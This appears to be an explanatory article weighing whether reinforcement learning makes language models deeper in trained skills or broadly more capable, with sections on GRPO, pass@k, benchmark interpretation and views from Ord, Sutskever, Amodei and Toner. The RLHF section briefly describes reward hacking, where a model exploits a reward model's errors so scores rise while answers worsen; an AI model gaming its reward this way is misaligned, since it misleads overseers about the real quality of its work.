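# Whether reinforcement learning makes language models deeper in trained skills or broadly more capable

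## Two ways of training a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating this produces a sentence, an essay or a working program. The quality of the result depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training.

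Most of the progress in language models since 2018 has come from two kinds of training. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and each error changes its weights a little. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers, something scores them, and the weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. Pre-training drove most of the gains until about 2023. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from RL on tasks with checkable answers, especially mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about how far these newer gains extend beyond the tasks used in training.

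### Predicting the next token

Take the sentence "Water boils at a hundred degrees." The model receives "Water boils at a hundred" and spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, with perhaps 20% on "degrees" and the rest on "and", "metres" and thousands of others. An algorithm compares this forecast with the token that actually follows and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made "degrees" likelier. Then it does the same at the next position, and in the next document, through trillions of tokens. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper behind OpenAI's first GPT model, wrote the goal as maximising

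L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of preceding tokens the model can see, and Θ stands for the weights. Because of the logarithm, doubling a token's probability counts the same whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so there is always something to gain from text that the model still predicts badly.

A model needs some knowledge of chess to predict a chess column well, and some Swahili to predict a Swahili recipe. The formula covers both predictions in the same sum, without specifying any skill. The model this process produces is called a base model, and everything developers do to it afterwards is called post-training.

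A base model continues documents, which doesn't always help the user. Given a question, it may write a second question, as if continuing an exam paper. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example answers and the model learns to reproduce them, again token by token.

Many requests have no single right answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such preferences to train OpenAI's GPT-3. They first fine-tuned it on answers that contractors had written to some 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked competing outputs, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts, as a single number, how much a person would like an answer. Finally, the team used RL to adjust the language model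 so that its answers scored higher. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

A reward model only estimates human preferences, and a language model trained against it for a long time tends to learn to exploit its errors. The score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

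### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model, which estimates the reward, with a small program that checks the answer and gives a reward only when it is correct. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that used this method.

Suppose the problem is a contest question whose answer is 204. The model attempts it several times, and the attempts differ because the software draws tokens partly at random. Each attempt is a long chain of reasoning, sometimes tens of thousands of tokens, that ends with a final answer in an agreed place, such as a box. The checker scores only that final answer, giving 1 for 204 and 0 for anything else. Nobody grades the reasoning or supplies a worked solution.

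The marks then have to become changes to the weights. One common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i has the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Say four attempts earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct attempt more probable, with a push proportional to 1.73, and the tokens of the wrong attempts less probable, with a push proportional to 0.58. On a similar problem the model is now slightly likelier to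 set off down the path that worked.

If all four attempts are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, point out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. They interviewed people who build and use RL tasks, several of whom wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

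GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a correct solution of 10,000 tokens has its wrong turns reinforced along with its good steps, and only averaging over many attempts separates the two. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, a bias that Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. With sixteen attempts, a lone success has an advantage of +3.87, while each success in an even split has +1. To keep training stable, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability and adds a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy.

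*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a large run that started from a base model with no SFT. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million marked attempts. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer, with more checking and more changes of approach, although the reward covered only the final answer and its format.

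SFT can train a model on a solution it would never have written, whereas RLVR can only strengthen what the model already produces occasionally. DeepSeek's explanation of the result relies on this. Its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so it could generate plausible attempts for RL to select from.

### Why mathematics and programming came first

A training run with millions of attempts needs a check that is fast and usually correct. In contest mathematics, a few lines of code can compare the model's final answer with the answer key. Programs can be checked with unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and compare the outputs with known ones. Comparing a program's text with a reference solution works badly because many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had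 already used unit tests for grading, on 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal logic, games, and factual questions with answers in a database as checkable domains.

There is no such check for open-ended tasks, such as writing an essay or advising someone whose marriage is in trouble. For these, developers use reward models instead, which risks reward hacking. Because of this risk, DeepSeek used preference scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final RL stage.

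The word "verifiable" also slightly overstates how reliable these rewards are. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. For example, a broken program can pass if the tests cover too little.

### From GPT-1 to agents

OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018, was pre-trained on about 7,000 unpublished books and then needed separate fine-tuning for every task. It beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. GPT-3, released two years later, was more than a thousand times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) found that an instruction or a few examples in the prompt could often replace the fine-tuning. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam,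 where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes the model's exam results mainly to pre-training and reports no training aimed at the exams. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that pre-training grew by a factor of a million from GPT-1 to GPT-4.

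The turn to RL became public in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* presented o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the AIME, o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt per problem, against 9.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, and its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more computing power for RL. OpenAI gave few details of the method. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper described its method in full. The model it trained by RL alone mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and did poorly at general writing, so for the released version, DeepSeek-R1, the company alternated SFT and RL and used both checkers and reward models. Released models usually combine training methods in this way, which makes it hard to attribute any one ability to RL.

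By 2026 the same approach had spread to agents, which are models that use tools such as a browser or a code editor over many steps. The checker inspects the outcome, such as whether the software's tests now pass or whether the database contains the right booking. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes RL on coding, search and more than 150 kinds of simulated software service. In *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), an agent's success rate on web research rose from about 0.22 to 0.52 during training, while its average response grew from under 3,000 tokens to around 40,000 because it read more pages before answering. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that RL on only about 6,000 examples raised a fairly small model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 41.8% to 56.4%.

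### What a score can hide

All these figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and a benchmark score depends on how many tries the model gets. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts at each problem, counting the c correct ones and computing

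pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance of choosing only failures. For the four attempts above, one of them correct, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 1/2.

The share of problems a model solves can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Chen and colleagues found that the model Codex solved 28.8% of their problems in one attempt and 70.2% within a hundred. On one of the harder problems, a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.005, which still gives about a 39% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A jump in pass@1 can therefore mean that a model solves new problems, or that it has become more reliable on problems it used to solve only occasionally.

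A second ambiguity is which skills improved. Depth is how much performance rises on the kinds of task trained directly. Breadth is how many skills improve, including skills that nobody trained or measured. Transfer connects the two. It is a change in performance on one kind of task caused by training on another. The invented scores below show two models that start at the same level and then go through different RL runs.

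| Test | Both models before RL | Model A after RL | Model B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (trained) | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Programming (trained) | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Finding errors in contracts (untrained) | 50 | 50 | 62 |
| Translating into Swahili (untrained) | 40 | 36 | 49 |
| Planning a hospital rota (untrained) | 45 | 46 | 58 |

Model A has gained depth without breadth, and Model B has gained both. If their developers published only the first two rows, readers could not tell the models apart. Reporting the average of all five tests would not help much either, because Model A's average rises from 40 to 55 even though its three untrained scores fell slightly overall.

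Model A's drop in Swahili is a case of forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability through later training. Forgetting can be severe. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, a small model solved 40% of a set of Python problems after training on code, but 17% after further training on mathematics alone. When the code and mathematics were mixed in a single stage, the model solved 39%.

Researchers call tests of the same kind as the training tasks in-domain and all others out-of-domain, so an out-of-domain test may still be close to the training tasks. In *DeepSeekMath*'s RL run, the out-of-domain tests were still mathematics, some of it in Chinese, so gains on them show real transfer, but only to similar tasks. *Tulu 3* tested a wider range of skills. RLVR on mathematics and on following exact instructions raised its smallest model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average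 over twelve varied tests rose from 64.4 to 64.8 and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The run was modest and the changes are small, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Model A better than Model B.

Someone reading a benchmark table usually wants to know about a task that is not in it. A hospital choosing a model to draft discharge letters will find scores for contest mathematics and bug-fixing, and has to guess from them how well the model would write letters. Brown and colleagues warned in 2020 that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks can score at a human level on a benchmark and still be worse at the underlying task than the score suggests. If RL makes models broadly more capable, as pre-training does, a higher mathematics score is some evidence that the model will write better letters. If RL's gains are deep but narrow, as Ord argues, the same score is much weaker evidence.

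## The claim that reinforcement learning is deep but narrow, and its rivals

### Ord's hypothesis

RL gives a model only one verdict per long attempt, so it provides far less information to learn from than pre-training would for the same computing power. Yet it produced striking results in 2025. In the essay published that autumn for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord tries to explain this with a "best guess" that the shortage of information reduces a model's breadth but not its depth.

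1. Pre-training covers nearly everything people write about. For every subject the developers had in mind, the model also trained on thousands of others, such as fashion advice, Ming dynasty politics and Harry Potter fan fiction.
2. So when a new model did better on a benchmark, it had usually improved at many untested things too.
3. RL trains a model on tasks that developers choose, and supplies much less information for the same computing power.
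4. That is enough information for great depth on the chosen tasks, but too little for gains across everything else.
5. As RL makes up more of training, a higher benchmark score therefore becomes weaker evidence about other skills, and new models have fewer abilities that surprise people.

The last step draws on the history of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which all had abilities that their developers discovered only when the public tried the models. Ord expects far fewer such surprises as RL grows. The forecast is about a trend, so one surprising model wouldn't refute it.

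The first two steps don't require pre-training to transfer well from one subject to another. Scores could rise together simply because pre-training was training all the skills at once. For example, nobody tested GPT-3 on fashion advice before release, but its training text contained plenty of it. Under RL, a skill outside the chosen tasks gets no training of its own, so it can improve only through transfer.

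The argument depends most on step 4, which has the least support. Ord admits that the information figures are only upper limits, that scoring partial success might raise them, and that much of what pre-training teaches is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. A small amount of information can also concern something very general. The habit of checking one's work, for example, takes few words to describe and would help with contracts as well as equations. Scarce information therefore limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't determine whether what the model learns applies to one subject or many.

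### The Atari and Go precedents

Ord's precedents come from DeepMind, Google's AI company, which became known in the 2010s for agents that learned games by RL. Its Atari agents reached superhuman scores. The company had hoped that practice at one video game would help with the next, but Ord says it was usually a hindrance. Its agent for the board game Go was also superhuman, but it could not play noughts and crosses.

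DeepMind's own papers support much of this. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer et al., 2018) observed that the learning algorithms of the period were general, but each agent could do only the one task it had trained on. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst et al., 2017) reported that researchers expected transfer between related tasks but usually didn't see it. When one network trains on several tasks, weight changes that help with one can interfere with another, or a single task can dominate the training.

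The board games followed the same pattern. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate copy from random weights for each game. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

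The board games are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem, though. Aske Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) confirms that a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well, but also mentions that each game had its own hand-designed input and output layers. A chess network has no proper way to take in a Go board, so its failure at Go is a poor test of whether what it learned about chess would transfer. Language models receive every task as text, so they don't have this problem.

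The Atari results were also more mixed than Ord's summary suggests. *Actor-Mimic* (2015) describes a network that trained on several games and then learned new ones. In Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball, the earlier training saved about 5 million frames of play, or about four days of computing at the time. It made little difference in Krull and Road Runner and had no clear benefit in Gopher. In Robotank, the only game with a first-person 3D view, it seemed to slow learning.

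Later work showed that a single network could learn many games. An earlier system, trained on 57 Atari games at once, had reached a median score of about 60%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. Hessel and colleagues adjusted the training so that every game had a similar influence on the network's weights, and the median rose to 110%. But their network's breadth came from practising all 57 games, and the result gave no evidence that learning one game helped with another.

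*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) comes closer to a counterexample. Its agents learned by RL across a vast range of computer-generated 3D worlds and multiplayer games. They then showed broad ability on held-out tasks, failing catastrophically on only a small percentage. The tasks all belonged to one family and were far less varied than human work, but RL produced this breadth without any pre-training on text.

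AlphaZero started from random weights, whereas a language model starts RL after training on most of what people have written. The game agents are therefore a reasonable warning about RL on narrow tasks, but they can't show what RL does to a network that is already broad. Aidan McLaughlin made a similar comparison in 2024, when o1 was new, recalling the earlier dream of "AlphaZero, but general" and complaining that the new reasoning models did badly on the problems people ought to care about.

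### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, started from a different puzzle, why models do very well on hard evaluations yet have little economic effect. He discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He gave the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points this out, the model apologises again and brings back the first.

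Sutskever had two possible explanations. The first, which he called the more whimsical, was that RL makes models a little too single-minded. The second was about how developers choose training tasks. They didn't have to choose subjects for pre-training, because they wanted all the text they could get. For RL they do have to choose, and Sutskever suspects that they take inspiration, often inadvertently, from the evaluations on which they want the next model to look good. If models also generalise poorly, they will do better on evaluations than in practical use.

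Sutskever compared this to two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and generate variations.

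The comparison explains how a brilliant contest programmer could be a mediocre colleague. Its implications for pre-training are less clear. Sutskever said the second student has "it", some talent for learning. Patel suggested that pre-training might be more like 10,000 hours of free practice in everything, in which case it would cover more than RL but generalise no better. Sutskever didn't settle the point, replying that pre-training's main strengths are that there is so much of it and that nobody has to think hard about what to include. Later in the interview he said that with more pre-training a model "gets better at everything, more or less uniformly".

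There is some evidence that evaluations shape the supply of RL tasks. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect, a company with a public hub for RL environments, offers bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. An environment is the setting in which a model works, such as a code repository or a copy of a website. One of their interviewees thought the creators of widely used benchmarks were probably the best at making tasks. This evidence doesn't show how much the largest companies train with their evaluations in mind.

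Sutskever and Ord describe much the same gap between models' scores and their usefulness, but differ about its cause. Sutskever attributes it to the choice of tasks and to a general weakness in how models learn. He says they generalise "dramatically worse than people", which would be a problem however well developers chose their tasks. He also mentions that RL gives relatively little learning per attempt, but he uses this to explain why RL needs so much computing power, not to explain the gap.

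### Amodei's reply

In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Patel raised a related objection with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Patel asked what the point was of building so many RL environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Slack, if models will soon learn on the fly as people do. Amodei answered that treating RL as any different from pre-training in this respect was a "red herring".

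Amodei argues from the history of pre-training. GPT-1 and the models before it trained on narrow collections of text. GPT-1's was literary, and a model that got better at predicting it did not get much better at other kinds of text. Generalisation appeared only with GPT-2, which trained on a broad scrape of web pages that people had linked to on Reddit. Amodei remembers giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, doing a rough linear regression on an example it had never seen. He thinks RL is on the same path. It began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks, and he expects generalisation to increase as it spreads. Anthropic therefore builds environments to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to teach every possible skill, just as it did not choose pre-training text to cover every possible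 sentence.

Amodei also expects the gains to extend to work that no program can check, and said that Anthropic was already seeing "substantial generalization" to such work. He still had doubts about tasks such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to do everything a program can check and much, but not all, of the rest.

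The analogy has a few weak points. By Amodei's account, GPT-1's training data was small as well as narrow, perhaps a billion words. GPT-2's data was both larger and broader, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. GPT-1 also generalised better than this history implies, since with fine-tuning it beat the best earlier systems on most of the tasks its developers tried. Amodei, whose company sells these models, gave no measurements of transfer from RL in the interview.

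The web already existed when OpenAI scraped it, whereas somebody has to build RL tasks, and this practical difference may matter more. Barber and Denain heard that a task typically costs $200 to $2,000, a copy of a website $20,000, and a good replica of a product like Slack about $300,000. One founder they interviewed said that AI companies concentrate on what is valuable and quantifiable. Even a varied set of tasks bought this way will probably include more office software than fan fiction.

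Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made the comparison before Amodei, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They conceded that RL-trained abilities generalised poorly and predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would change that. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. They estimate that, at five minutes each, DeepSeek-R1's roughly 600,000 mathematics problems amount to six years of human work, and that spending as much computing power on RL as on pre-training would require something like 10,000 years' worth of tasks. They propose drawing these tasks from existing software. The model would have to reproduce a program from a detailed specification, and a checker would compare the copy's behaviour with the original's. They suspect that even this would leave models short of the open-ended abilities people have,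 such as high-level management.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that training should vary the rules of the environment, because adding tasks under fixed rules leaves agents brittle when the interface or the behaviour of their surroundings changes. On that view, five hundred exercises in one copy of a spreadsheet program provide very little variety, because the program works the same way in all of them.

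### Toner's two questions

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, published some months before Ord's essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner asked where, beyond mathematics and coding, computers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in auto-graded areas spill over into other tasks. AI could keep advancing rapidly if automatic grading works in enough areas for developers to train most skills directly, or if there is enough spillover to make that unnecessary.

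Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Whether a reaction will produce a certain chemical is a factual question, for example, but answering it takes a laboratory. Conversely, writing a poem under strict constraints has no single right answer, but a computer can easily check whether the poem meets them. Using another language model as a judge extends grading to almost any subject, but the judge may reward the wrong thing.

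She saw encouraging signs of spillover in the spring of 2025. Reasoning models had learned to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and break a problem into parts, which should be useful well outside mathematics. But spillover is hard to identify, as her example of OpenAI's Deep Research shows. This tool, which searches the web and writes reports, had strong reviews, and OpenAI said that it had trained the model by RL on browsing tasks. Outsiders could not tell whether the company had found a way to grade web research on a large scale, or whether earlier training on mathematics and code had made the model so adaptable that a little browsing practice was enough.

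Toner guessed that automatic grading would spread to some new areas but cover only a small share of useful work, and that spillover would then let developers train models to do the rest with small, hand-made sets of examples. She didn't know how much work each set would cover. One set might be enough for managing an online business, or every part of the job, down to booking a flight, might need its own.

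### Four different claims

Someone who calls RL narrow may mean any of these:

- **Little transfer:** RL on one kind of task does little for other kinds.
- **Less transfer than pre-training:** RL may help with other tasks, but by less than pre-training does.
- **Scarce information:** RL is narrow because each attempt tells the model so little.
- **Narrow tasks:** RL is narrow because developers have trained on only a few kinds of task.

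The claim that RL on one skill transfers little to others is the easiest to test. Researchers can train a model by RL on mathematics alone and test it before and after on a distant subject, such as contract law. Large, repeatable gains in that subject would be evidence against the claim.

Suppose that extra pre-training and an RL run each raise a model's mathematics score by ten points, while pre-training raises its score on contracts by six points and RL raises it by two. RL has then transferred something, but its gains are less broad. The six points may not be transfer, however, because the extra pre-training text probably included contracts. To measure transfer alone, a researcher would have to remove the legal text from it. If the six points then shrank to two, pre-training would have produced broader gains than RL but no more transfer, as Patel suggested. Ord's conclusion about benchmarks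 would still hold, since it depends on breadth.

The other two claims are about causes, and both could be partly right. If scarce information is the main cause, training on a wider range of tasks will have a limited effect, and the problem will get worse as tasks get longer. If the choice of tasks is the main cause, money and effort can fix it. One test is to spread the same number of attempts, of the same length, over more kinds of task. A large improvement in untrained skills would suggest that task choice is the cause, because the number of pass-or-fail verdicts would hardly have changed. Another test is to keep the tasks the same and grade them in more detail. An improvement in untrained skills would then favour the information explanation.

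The main positions can be compared with evidence in the same way. Some of these predictions follow from each person's arguments but are not forecasts they stated themselves.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ord: scarce information costs breadth | As RL grows, benchmark gains are a poorer guide to untested skills, and surprise abilities become rarer | Models with far more RL keep improving at untrained skills as much as earlier models did for the same benchmark gain |
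| Sutskever: developers choose tasks with evaluations in mind, and models generalise poorly | Models do better on familiar evaluations than on similar everyday work | New models improve as much on unfamiliar practical work as on well-known benchmarks |
| Amodei: broad RL will generalise as broad pre-training did | Spillover grows as the range of tasks widens, and reaches work that no program can check | Spillover stays small even after training on many very different tasks |
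| Toner: some new grading, then useful spillover | After large auto-graded runs, small sets of examples are enough for many new areas | Each new area needs about as much RL as mathematics did |

Ord and Amodei disagree less about the models of 2025 than this table might suggest. Amodei's analogy implies that RL on contest mathematics alone shouldn't generalise very well, just as training GPT-1 on literary text didn't. A mathematics-only experiment that finds little transfer is therefore compatible with both views. They disagree about what happens when the training becomes much more varied.

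## How broad the gains from pre-training were

Ord doubts that RL will improve models as broadly as pre-training did, while Amodei expects that it will. Results from 2019 to 2022 confirm that pre-training improved many skills at once, though unevenly. The reason the gains were broad matters at least as much for the comparison with RL, but these results don't establish it.

### Tasks nobody trained for

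In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) wanted to train a model on text that wasn't chosen for particular tasks. They gathered about 8 million documents using only Reddit links that other users had upvoted. They trained GPT-2 on these documents, then tested it on standard language tasks without further training.

GPT-2's best result was in reading comprehension. The CoQA test asks conversational questions about a passage and scores answers from 0 to 100 by their overlap with human answers. GPT-2 scored 55, which matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 CoQA questions. The best specialised system scored close to the human level of 89. GPT-2 was much weaker on other tasks. Its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random, and it correctly answered only 4.1% of a set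 of factual questions. Radford and colleagues wrote that there were undoubtedly many practical tasks on which it did no better than chance.

GPT-3 came a year later with over a hundred times as many weights and a much larger body of text.

| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 55 | 85 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63% | 86% |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 71% | 89% |
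| French to English (BLEU) | 11.5 | 39.2 |
| English to French (BLEU) | 5 | 32.6 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4.1% | 29.9% |

BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. The GPT-3 results are from runs with worked examples in the prompt. GPT-2 had such examples only for translation and factual questions, so the comparison in the first three rows slightly favors GPT-3. Without examples, GPT-3 still scored 81.5 on CoQA and 76% on LAMBADA.

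Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same amount of text. Average accuracy over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, but gains on individual tasks were uneven. The second-largest model got two-digit addition right about half the time and three-digit addition less than 10% of the time, while the largest scored 100% and 80%. Yet the largest model could hardly ever read a word spelled backwards, and it scored only 49.4% on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where random guessing would score 50%.

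### The tasks that stayed flat

BIG-bench (2022) is a better test of breadth because researchers contributed more than 200 tasks, from Swahili proverbs to sudoku. Its organisers asked for tasks that they thought language models couldn't yet do, so it probably understates progress on more ordinary work. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorts 210 of the tasks by how scores changed as models grew, up to Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights. Its lists give these totals:

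| Scores as models grew | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Stayed near chance, then rose clearly | 67 |
| Never beat chance | 45 |
| Beat chance but did not track size | 27 |
| Fell | 5 |
| Unclear, for example because the task had too few questions | 8 |

About 60% of the tasks improved with model size and 37% did not. These percentages are rough, because two of the researchers sorted the tasks by hand and had to judge what counted as "near chance". Still, a third or more of the tasks did not improve, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a larger model gets better at everything.

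The table also gives some support to Ord's memory of the period. Performance rose after a flat stretch on 67 tasks, and on 42 of them a version of PaLM was the first model in the comparison to succeed. That is a lot of new abilities for one family of models, and they included spotting anachronisms, understanding fables and answering questions in Persian.

The flat tasks included multistep arithmetic, mathematical induction, program synthesis, a Python programming challenge and finding checkmate in one move. Tasks tagged as computer code or as needing several steps were especially likely to be flat. Visual puzzles were too, which is less surprising because the models read only text. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, bigger models gained most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Pre-training was therefore weakest, at the time, in many of the areas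 where RL was later used. RL may appear narrow partly because developers used it where pre-training had left the most room for improvement.

A model can improve while its score stays nearly flat. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently, will score about 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time will score 59%. If accuracy per digit improves steadily between those levels, most of the rise in the score comes late. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many sudden jumps in scores arise this way, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the point with measures that improve smoothly while accuracy jumps.

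The choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain why performance on some tasks jumps suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports three tasks in which the jump remained under every available measure, including some that gave partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks three BIG-bench tasks against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and finds a tipping point in each. Whatever the cause, benchmark scores could show no progress for several generations of models and then rise sharply. Pre-training's broad gains were much easier to see in an average over many tasks than to predict for any particular task.

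### Did skills transfer, or was everything in the text?

Pre-training may have improved performance on many tasks together because learning one task helped with others (transfer). It may instead have done so because the text already contained examples of nearly every task, so the model trained on them all at once (coverage).

Radford and colleagues leaned towards explaining the gains by the training text's coverage of tasks. They thought a large enough model would learn tasks that people demonstrate in ordinary writing, because doing the task helps to predict what comes next. In one sentence from their web pages, for example, a speaker complains about the word "perfume" and gives the French. Such sentences work as translation exercises even though nobody wrote them to teach translation.

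The clearest measurements of coverage come from models that handle images as well as text. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, mostly things that can appear in a picture. They counted how often each concept occurred in five large collections of captioned images and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. "Zero-shot" means doing a task without having trained on examples of it, which was how people usually described these models' successes.

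Performance on a concept followed the logarithm of its frequency. As a formula,

score ≈ a + b log₁₀ n

where n is the number of training examples containing the concept, and a and b are constants for a given model and test. If going from 100 examples to 1,000 adds ten points, the next ten points take 10,000 examples and the ten after that take 100,000. Rare concepts did badly across the board, and most concepts were rare.

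Udandarao and colleagues tested whether models do better on common concepts only because a large collection is likely to contain near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained on the rest. Models still did better on more common concepts. The relationship also held for a wholly artificial collection with no real images or captions.

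This is good evidence that coverage matters for image models, but recognising a type of fish is very different from drafting a contract. A count of fish pictures also leaves out anything a model learned about fish from pictures of other animals. The result therefore suggests a limit on how far transfer can replace direct examples, but it doesn't show that transfer contributed nothing.

BIG-bench offers a similar but rougher hint for language models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, although both were larger and were trained with more computing power. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* suggests that PaLM's training text may be the reason, since it contained more code and more languages than LaMDA's. One of the 14 tasks was answering questions in Persian. But PaLM's design also differed, for instance in how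 it split up numbers, and nobody trained the extra models needed to separate the causes.

Some of the evidence for transfer comes from GPT-3's arithmetic. Brown and colleagues searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit additions from their test and found only 17. The model got 80% right, so it could not have been looking up most of the answers. Its mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a one, also suggest that it was attempting the calculation. However, the web contains many other sums, so GPT-3 had generalised from some additions to others. This is much narrower transfer than learning addition from text about an unrelated subject, such as chemistry.

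Success on invented tasks is harder to explain by coverage in the training text. One puzzle put a random punctuation mark or space between every two letters of a word, and GPT-3 had to restore the original. It restored 8% of the words when given only an instruction and 67% when the prompt included examples. The researchers thought such puzzles were unlikely to appear in the training text, though they couldn't be certain, and took the improvement as a sign that the model was learning the task from the prompt. Amodei gave Patel a similar example, recalling a model that could roughly fit a line to house prices.

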